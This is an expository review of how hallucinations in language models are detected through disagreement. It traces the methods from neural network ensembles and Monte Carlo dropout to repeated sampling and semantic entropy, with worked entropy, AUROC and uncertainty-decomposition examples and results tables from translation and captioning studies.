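# From Ensemble Disagreement to Sampling Consistency in Detecting Language Model Hallucination

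## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean for a model to be uncertain?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The models write fluently even when what they write is false, and researchers call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations. Some methods detect hallucinations through disagreement, without a reference work or a human checker. Researchers ask the same question several times and treat the answer as doubtful if the replies conflict.

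For decades, researchers have used ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately for the same task, and treated disagreement among the networks as a sign that a prediction might be wrong. Training several large language models for this purpose is too expensive for nearly everyone, so researchers now usually ask one model the same question several times and look for disagreement among its answers. Whether this disagreement provides the same information as disagreement within an ensemble depends on why a single model's answers vary.

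### How one model gives different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

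Sampling means picking each token at random according to these probabilities, and a sample is one complete output drawn this way. A setting called temperature controls how varied the samples are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same question gets the same answer every time.

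Agreement between samples therefore means little unless we know the temperature, and researchers use different temperatures. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared samples drawn at temperature 1, while *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5.

### Hallucinations, and variation that is no hallucination

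*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition of an AI hallucination, "a plausible but false or misleading response", and mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for filing legal research that contained invented cases. A working definition is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. For example, a summary is unsupported if it adds facts missing from the document.

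Research papers define "hallucination" much less consistently than the dictionary does. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want a stricter definition that excludes wrong answers accompanied by "I'm not sure".

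Some hallucinations change each time the question is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a false claim whose content is arbitrary and can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Models are prone to confabulating birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training. They argue that later training does not necessarily fix this, because most benchmarks give a point for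 a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

Suppose a weak model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" every time. This is a confident error, a wrong answer that a model gives in nearly all its samples. Tan and colleagues define a stricter version, the self-consistent error. They take the model's answer at temperature 0, draw fifteen more samples, and apply the label only if the first answer is wrong and all sixteen mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues attribute some such errors to training text that contains a common misconception.

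"Confident" here refers only to how often the answer recurs, not to its tone. The model also gave the three wrong birthdays without hedging.

Real errors do not always fit into one category. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The variation in its answers gives some warning of an error, but repeating the question never produced the correct answer, which is 1.

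The third case involves no error. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The film opened in the United States on 16 November 2001 and in Japan on 1 December, and the question names no country, so a model that alternates between the two dates is right both times. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving each question a set of one or more acceptable answers and counting a response as a hallucination only if it falls outside the set. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a well-known collection of Google queries, are ambiguous in some such way.

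So a detector that reacts to varying answers should catch the invented birthday, miss Sydney, and raise a false alarm over Harry Potter.

Kim and colleagues also use the word "confabulation", but for an error that persists through every rewording of the question and every change of sampling settings. Sydney could count as a confabulation under their definition, but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. When Farquhar and colleagues asked about the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, an error that fits only their own definition. Their definition is the useful one for repeated sampling because it covers the errors that asking again can expose.

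### Putting numbers on it

To call a model uncertain about a question, in the sense that matters for sampling, is to say that its probability is spread over answers with different meanings. Entropy measures how widely. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the birthday question, three different dates in three attempts give each date an estimated probability of 1/3, and so

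H = −3 × (1/3) × log₂(1/3) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

If every sampled answer is Sydney, the entropy is 0 bits. If the answers are split evenly between two Harry Potter dates, it is 1 bit. These are estimates from small samples, and the number of samples limits how high they can go. With ten samples, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, even if the model's probability is spread over every day of the year. Farquhar and colleagues use natural logarithms; dividing their values by 0.693 converts them to bits without changing the ranking of questions. Answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", must be counted as one, which is why the measure is called semantic entropy.

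This calculation requires only the text of the answers, so it can be used with the many commercial models that offer only black-box access, where a user can read the output but not the probabilities or internal states behind it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish black-box access from grey-box access, where the provider also exposes some signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access, where everything is open to inspection.

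A doubt score such as entropy is useful only if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The usual test is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher doubt scores than wrong ones.

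A toy test has four answers. Two are wrong, the birthday at 1.58 bits and Sydney at 0, and two are right, Harry Potter at 1 bit and an easy sum at 0. AUROC is the fraction of wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, with a tie counted as half. The birthday scores higher than both right answers, Sydney ties with the sum, and Sydney scores lower than Harry Potter. That makes 2.5 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is this low because Sydney is a confident error and Harry Potter is a right answer to an ambiguous question.

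AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but it gives little information about what a user would gain. To measure that, researchers use selective answering, in which the system declines the questions with the highest doubt scores and they measure accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the system declines the 20 most doubtful, 15 of which the model had wrong. It then gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or about 81%. Declining 20 at random would have left accuracy near 70%. Papers report accuracy at a fixed share of questions answered, such as 80% or 90%, or average it over all possible shares.

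### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a muddle over labels

Researchers in statistics and machine learning have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use an example from weather forecasting. If a forecaster is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she has too little data to trust that figure, her uncertainty about the figure is epistemic.

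This split seems easy to apply to the earlier questions. A model's uncertainty about the birthday is epistemic, because training on enough documents that state the date would remove it. Its uncertainty about the film is aleatoric, because no amount of training text would reveal which country the user meant.

Researchers disagree about which measurable quantities to call aleatoric and which to call epistemic. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) calls the variation among one model's samples aleatoric and keeps "epistemic" for differences between models. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) says that a model's probabilities flatten out when it lacks the answer, and classes that flattening as epistemic. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in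 Large Language Models* (2025), classes variation across sampling runs as "mixed". *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes the formula that ensemble researchers use to split uncertainty in two and swaps its labels, because its method holds the model fixed and varies the question, for instance by adding which country "this country" refers to, so disagreement between the versions reflects ambiguity.

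Hamidieh and colleagues' label does not fit the birthday case under the plain definitions. The three dates are variation within one model, and more data would remove that variation. Their usage is consistent only if one treats the model as fixed and asks how unpredictable its output is.

Confusion about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty extends beyond language models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes it to using two words for many distinct quantities. Kirchhof and colleagues show that even definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict. In their example, a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses: the answer is always yes, or it is always no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many remain, since only two are left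 out of infinitely many. Conversation further blurs the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because a chatbot can resolve supposedly irreducible uncertainty about a film by asking "In which country?"

It is safer to use terms that describe what is measured without implying a cause. Within-model spread is how much one model's samples differ from each other in meaning. Between-model disagreement is how much the answers of different models differ, beyond the spread within each model.

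Answers from different models show disagreement between the models only if they vary more than each model's own answers do. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. One answer from each model is not enough to tell whether the models disagree with one another. If each model would have named a new title every time it was asked, three samples from any one of them would have looked just as scattered. If each had repeated its own title ten times, the spread within each model would have been zero, and only a comparison between models would have revealed a problem.

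Asking a single model the same question repeatedly exposes the birthday error but not the Sydney error. Without looking up the answer, only another model that says Canberra could expose the Sydney error, and other models may also say Sydney because they learn from much of the same text. The practical choice is how to divide a fixed number of answers among models. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, compare ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five. In the extreme case, the question is whether asking one model ten times can stand in for asking ten models once each.

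## Why did disagreement among separately trained networks become a warning sign?

Researchers first trained several networks for the same task to get better answers, and only later treated disagreement among them as a warning that an answer might be wrong. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce errors on a set of examples. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same examples usually produce networks that make somewhat different mistakes. Around 1990, researchers commonly trained many networks, kept the one that did best on examples not used in training, and discarded the others.

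Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon, in *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990), proposed keeping all the networks trained for a task and letting them vote. Suppose five networks answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three networks are wrong at once, which happens about 16% of the time. With eleven networks, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. But if all the networks fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single network.

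Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, worked out the equivalent for numerical predictions. If the errors of N networks are uncorrelated and average to zero, averaging the predictions divides the mean squared error by N. On handwritten characters, a weighted average of ten networks that started from different random weights always did at least as well as the best single network. But when they added networks one by one on capital letters, the gains stopped after six or eight, because the errors of further networks overlapped with those of earlier ones. Perrone and Cooper used the differences between networks only to cancel errors, and did not treat disagreement over a particular character as a reason to doubt the answer.

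The use of disagreement as a warning sign came from work on a different problem, how to choose training examples when labels are expensive. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training a committee of learners on the same data, then asking for the label of an input on which the committee splits evenly. One of their examples is a game of guessing a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each query names a number and gets the reply "higher" or "lower", and each committee member is a guess that fits all the replies so far. When the members split evenly on a query, the reply rules out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, which gives up to one bit of information. When they agree, it will probably rule out little. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries if the committee chooses them, but only in inverse proportion to that number if they are random.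 In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved a similar exponential result for a broader class of learning problems.

The members all fit the same data, so where they differ, the data do not determine the answer. This is the basic reason for treating disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. It relies on the assumption, which Seung and colleagues state explicitly, that the learners can represent the true rule. If they can't, the whole committee can agree on something false.

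### An exact relation between disagreement and error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found a simple identity connecting disagreement to error. Let y be the true value, vᵢ the prediction of member i, and v̄ the average prediction. Then

(y − v̄)² = average of (y − vᵢ)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)²

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The identity follows from writing y − vᵢ as (y − v̄) + (v̄ − vᵢ), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their average sum to zero. The identity also holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and sum to one.

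Suppose the true value is 10 and three networks predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The average prediction is 11, and the squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9. The disagreement is the average of these distances, 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the direct calculation, (11 − 10)² = 1.

For a given average member error, each extra unit of disagreement lowers the ensemble's error by one unit. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!" But it is hard to increase disagreement without making the members worse. They tried withholding different examples from each of five networks that were learning a square wave. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none, so the added variety only made up for the lost data. A year later, Sollich and Krogh's *Learning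 with ensembles* showed for a simple linear model that a large ensemble can benefit from members that overfit, or follow the quirks of their training examples too closely.

The identity also explains why disagreement can serve as a warning. Computing disagreement doesn't require y, so it can be done on new inputs whose answers are unknown. Because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the average member error is always at least as large as the disagreement. Strong disagreement therefore means that the average member error is large, but the members can also be wrong when they agree. If all three networks had predicted 14, the disagreement would have been 0 and the squared error 16.

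When networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but their average can still be right. For example, if the correct value is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 12, both are wrong but their average is exactly right.

Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for the square wave. They repeatedly searched 800 random inputs for the one on which five networks disagreed most, then added that input and its correct value to the training set. The resulting ensembles had clearly lower error than ensembles trained on the same number of random examples.

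### Deep ensembles

Two decades later networks were much larger, and they often gave wrong answers with high probability. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a recipe that became the standard for comparison:

1. Use a network that outputs a probability for every possible answer, and train it with a proper scoring rule. This is a score whose expected value is best when the network's probabilities match the true ones.
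2. Optionally, also train on slightly altered inputs, with each alteration chosen to increase the network's error.
3. Repeat the training several times on the full dataset, starting from different random weights and shuffling the examples differently. Five networks is the suggested default.
4. Average the networks' probabilities.

Older ensemble methods usually trained each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and shuffling the data gave enough variety. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of test images, five together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%.

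Their test on unfamiliar inputs more closely resembles hallucination. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so every available answer was wrong. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks, meaning the ensemble became less confident about letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Training them separately did not help there, because the resemblance misled all of them.

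Different random starting weights are enough to make separately trained networks disagree. Training is like a descent through a landscape in which each position is a setting of all the weights and the height is the error on the training examples. The landscape has many valleys, and *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different ones. If every valley contained the same function in a different arrangement of weights, the networks would all make the same predictions, and there would be no disagreement to use as a warning.

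In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the predictions of image classifiers trained from different random starts to check whether they had learned different functions. The networks reached similar accuracy but disagreed about which images belonged to which class. Snapshots from a single training run agreed with each other far more. So did variants made by perturbing the weights of one finished network, even when the perturbed weights were far from the originals.

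They then showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how far the predicted probabilities diverged within each group of five. The divergence was 0.384 for independently trained networks, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three ways of perturbing one network's weights. Varying the starting weights produced more variety than varying the order of the training examples. On hardware that repeats calculations exactly, fixing both the weights and the order produced the same function every time. Even the independently trained networks were less diverse than they would have been with independent errors, which was Hansen and Salamon's ideal.

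### Monte Carlo dropout, a cheap substitute

A deep ensemble of five networks requires five training runs. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had already proposed a method that requires only one. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. The same input then gives a slightly different prediction on each pass, and one can average the predictions and measure their spread as if they came from separate networks.

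This method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs one training run and one stored network. It does not save computation at prediction time, because a hundred predictions still take a hundred passes. All the predictions also come from one set of learned weights. Fort and colleagues found that dropout samples stayed close to the function of the original network and never reached the functions learned from other random starts. In the digits-and-letters test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that dropout assigned some letters to a digit with near certainty, and that adding samples raised dropout's entropy on letters much more slowly than adding networks raised the ensemble's.

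### A test on altered data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of these methods on data that differed from the training data. The image tests used CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, applied at five strengths each. The ensembles had ten members, and dropout used 128 passes per image.

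They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.2. They also tested temperature scaling, which applies the temperature formula to a single trained network, using the T that makes its probabilities most accurate on ordinary held-out data. The table gives the calibration error at the median distortion and at the 75th percentile, where only a quarter of the distortions gave worse results.

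| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 at the median, but the ensemble did much better where distortion did the most damage. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit. Dropout gained little beyond about five passes, so its 128 passes could not make up for having only one network.

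Ensembles did not always perform best. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, their median calibration error was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097, although their probabilities were more accurate overall. On handwritten digits, another method performed better. Ensembles did best in a test with DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

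These figures describe the averaged prediction. An average can be uncertain because the members disagree or because each member is itself uncertain, and calibration error does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Entropy does allow the two to be separated. Let pₘ(y) be the probability that member m gives to answer y, and let p̄(y) be the average over members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

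H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Since p̄ is the average of the pₘ, the first p̄(y) in the sum can be replaced by that average:

H(p̄) = average over m of [−Σ pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y)]

Next, −log₂ p̄(y) equals −log₂ pₘ(y) + log₂ (pₘ(y)/p̄(y)). Substituting this gives

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + average of Σ pₘ(y) log₂ (pₘ(y)/p̄(y))

The first term is the members' average entropy. The second is the disagreement, which is never negative and is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, it is the divergence that Fort and colleagues measured. It is also called the mutual information between the answer and the member. If someone picks a member at random and draws an answer from it, the mutual information is the average number of bits one learns about the answer by being told which member it was.

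Here are four members choosing between answers A and B:

| Members' probabilities | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give A and B 50% each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two are certain of A, two of B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two give A 90%, two give B 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| All four are certain of A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, the averaged prediction is 50% for each answer, so a user who saw only the average could not distinguish them. When all four members give each answer 50%, knowing which member produced an answer doesn't help you guess it. When two members are certain of A and two are certain of B, knowing the member tells you the answer. This is the evenly split committee of Seung and colleagues, and it provides the same one bit of information. The last row has no uncertainty of either kind, even if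 the right answer is B.

Ensemble researchers usually call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, but these labels are no more reliable for an ensemble than for one model's samples. Four networks might all assign 50/50 odds because the outcome is random or because none of them has learned the answer.

### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that an ensemble outperforms its members but dispute that disagreement among them provides anything a single larger network could not.

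Their first piece of evidence is that on unfamiliar images, disagreement rises, as earlier researchers had reported, but so does the uncertainty of each member. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same. If disagreement detected missing knowledge separately from the members' own uncertainty, it should have been higher on the unfamiliar images. They therefore advise caution about calling disagreement epistemic.

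They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of about the same overall accuracy. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. For the score they used, disagreement equals the expected gain from averaging, by a version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. So disagreement mostly marked the images on which a wider network would also have done better.

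Finally, they plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on unfamiliar ones for over two hundred single networks, which fell along a line. Ensembles fell on the same line, even those that mixed different designs. The ensembles did better on unfamiliar images only to the extent that they did better on familiar ones.

An earlier result from Ovadia and colleagues seems to conflict with this. To test whether ensembles did better simply because they were larger, they doubled the width of their single networks, but this did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion. The results are compatible because Abe and colleagues compare an ensemble with a single network that already performs as well, and doubling the width does not necessarily produce such a network. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one is not always straightforward, and they still regard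 ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance.

Their argument is strong against the claim that ensembles have a special ability to recognise unfamiliar data, but weaker against using disagreement as a warning of error. If a better network would do better on an image, the current answer deserves doubt, and disagreement finds such images without anyone having to build the better network. The matched comparison was also between familiar and unfamiliar images, not between right and wrong answers. It therefore leaves open whether, when the members' individual confidence is the same, answers they disagree on are more often wrong than answers they agree on.

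## How did the ensemble signal pass into text generation?

Around 2020, researchers in machine translation and speech recognition began applying ensemble methods to models that produce sentences. Some trained several models, while others used Monte Carlo dropout to get varied outputs from one model. By 2023, two groups working on large language models were instead comparing random samples from one unchanged model.

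### Why text is harder than images

An image classifier gives one probability to each label in a fixed list, so comparing two classifiers means comparing two lists of numbers. A language model produces a new list for every token, and each list depends on the tokens before it, as Kang and colleagues point out. If two translation models produce different first words, they are then continuing different sentences, and their next lists are not directly comparable.

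Text generation also has too many possible outputs to list. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ different strings of twenty tokens. The formula that splits an ensemble's uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement sums over every possible answer. This is easy for ten image classes but impossible for text, so researchers have to estimate the sum from a handful of sentences.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that different sentences can also express the same answer, whereas an image in class 17 cannot be in class 29. If a model gives "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" a probability of 50% each, the entropy over sentences is 1 bit, even though all the probability is on one answer, Paris.

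Length causes a further problem, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token sentence has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token sentence only 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues note that this works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

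### Ensembles that translate and transcribe

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) applied deep ensembles to text generation with few changes. They trained ten models to translate English into German, ten to translate English into French, and six to transcribe recordings of people reading books aloud. The models in each group differed only in their random starting weights.

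The ensemble averages its members' probabilities at each step and generates a few likely sentences by beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable. At each position, every member predicts the next token from the same preceding words, so their predictions can be compared like those of an ensemble of classifiers. This comparison gives the total uncertainty and the disagreement among members for each token. Averaging either measure over the tokens gives a score for the sentence.

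An exact estimate of the usual disagreement term, the mutual information, would require sampling sentences from each member separately. Malinin and Gales avoided this cost with a new measure, reverse mutual information, in which the member and the average swap places:

average over m of Σ p̄(y) log₂ (p̄(y)/pₘ(y))

The weights in the sum now come from the averaged prediction p̄, so sentences sampled from the ensemble as a whole are enough to estimate it. In a two-member ensemble where one member gives answer A 90% probability and the other gives answer B 90%, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the reverse version is 0.74 bits. The reverse version is higher because it puts more weight on answers to which the ensemble gives high probability and one member gives low probability.

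Total uncertainty worked better than disagreement for finding bad outputs. On a scale where 0% is a random ranking and 100% a perfect one, total uncertainty scored 45.8% on German translations, and the best measure of disagreement scored 28.9%. On clear speech, the figures were 65.9% and 61.0%. The translation figures are hard to interpret because Malinin and Gales judged quality by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, so a good translation in different words gets a low score.

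Disagreement was more useful for recognising unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales gave the English-to-German models transcripts of speech, English sentences with the words in random order, and French sentences. The table shows the AUROC, here the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than an ordinary English one. The last column shows a simpler method, which scores an input only by how much the members' separate translations overlap.

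| Input | Total uncertainty | Disagreement in probabilities | Disagreement in texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| English in random order | 0.827 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 | 0.468 |

With French input, the models often copied the sentence with high confidence instead of translating it. Total uncertainty was therefore lower than for ordinary English, and its AUROC fell far below 0.5. The members' probabilities still differed enough to detect the French input. Comparing only the output texts lost most of this signal, even with ten separately trained models, because ten copies of the same French sentence look like perfect agreement.

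Malinin and Gales also objected that comparing texts takes more computation, because every ensemble member has to generate its own translation. They added that longer sentences probably look more diverse because they have more places to differ.

### Several translations from one network

Other researchers accepted these drawbacks because comparing texts let them work with one trained network. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) trained a model to translate German into English and then gave it Dutch, which shares many words with German. They translated each sentence ten times with dropout switched on and summed (1 − BLEU)² over all pairs of translations. BLEU measures the overlap between two texts, so a pair with an overlap of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum, while a pair with an overlap of 0.1 adds 0.81.

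The score separated the two languages well. Even the shortest Dutch sentences averaged a score of 4,772, against 2,794 for the longest German ones. Low disagreement also indicated better translations of ordinary German. The 20% of translations with the least disagreement had a BLEU score of 42.9 (out of 100), compared with 32.1 for a random 20%. But on familiar text, when the model had millions of training sentences, the probability of the translation predicted its quality about as well. Disagreement had a clear advantage only when training data were scarce or the input was unfamiliar.

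This seems to conflict with the French result, where comparing texts failed. The results probably differ because the models failed in different ways. They turned the Dutch sentences into nonsense that changed with every run, including long strings of "rivalrivalrival", but produced stable copies of the French sentences. Comparing texts reveals an unfamiliar input only if the model responds to it erratically.

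Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested a similar method against human judgement. They took sentences from Wikipedia in six language pairs, and professional translators rated the machine translations from 0 to 100. The model translated each sentence 30 times under dropout. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of translations:

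similarity = [sum of sim(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two of the N translations, and sim is Meteor, a measure of word overlap that can also match synonyms. Thirty translations make 435 pairs, although using more than ten helped very little.

One Estonian sentence says that people fish for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The model translated this as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." Under dropout, it also produced a silver bullet, a penny, and a puzzle caught in "the chicken's gavel". For a sentence it translated well, the versions differed only in details such as "split" versus "gap".

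The table shows how strongly several scores correlate with the human ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair. The last column is for a separate model that Fomicheva and colleagues trained on thousands of human ratings.

| Language pair | Probability of the translation | Probability averaged over dropout runs | Similarity of 30 translations | Model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
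| Sinhala–English | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.473 |
| Nepali–English | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.546 |
| Estonian–English | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| Romanian–English | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.763 |
| English–German | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 0.273 |
| English–Chinese | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.371 |

Similarity worked best for Sinhala and Nepali, where the translation models had little training data. It worked badly for German, where nearly all the translations were good, so there was little variation in quality to detect.

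This method is halfway between an ensemble and repeated sampling. As in an ensemble, the network changes from one run to the next, because dropout switches off different units. But the score uses only the generated texts, not their probabilities. Adapting the method to check a chatbot's answers only requires keeping the network fixed and finding another source of variation.

### From poor translations to hallucinations

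These studies looked for bad translations and unfamiliar inputs, which are not always hallucinations. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) explicitly proposed that hallucinations in image captions, summaries and translations were all related to uncertainty about the next token. Other researchers had explained these hallucinations separately. (Yijun Xiao is not the Tim Xiao of the Dutch experiment.)

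They tested this on four captioning model designs, counting an object or action as a hallucination if the caption mentioned it but the picture did not contain it. At the lowest entropy level, three of the designs hallucinated no verbs, and the fourth hallucinated 3% of them. At the highest level, 22% to 44% of verbs were hallucinated.

Xiao and Wang then trained five models of each design and split the uncertainty into the members' average entropy, which they call aleatoric, and the disagreement between members, which they call epistemic. Disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucinated objects in all four designs, at 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for average entropy. Both correlations are weak, and in one design they were nearly equal, at 0.313 for disagreement and 0.299 for average entropy.

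A second experiment gives better evidence that the two parts differ. Xiao and Wang changed beam search to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each candidate's log-probability. In one design, the strongest penalty on disagreement reduced hallucinations from 5.5% to 3.6%, and 4.6% of captions became generic. The strongest penalty on average entropy reduced hallucinations only to 4.1%, and 28.4% of captions became generic ones such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". A stock phrase is predictable whatever the picture shows, so a penalty on entropy favours it.

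The method worked less well for sentences describing tables of facts. A mild penalty on disagreement raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but with a stronger penalty the share was only 80%, and fluency fell from 92% to 73%. Xiao and Wang also acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

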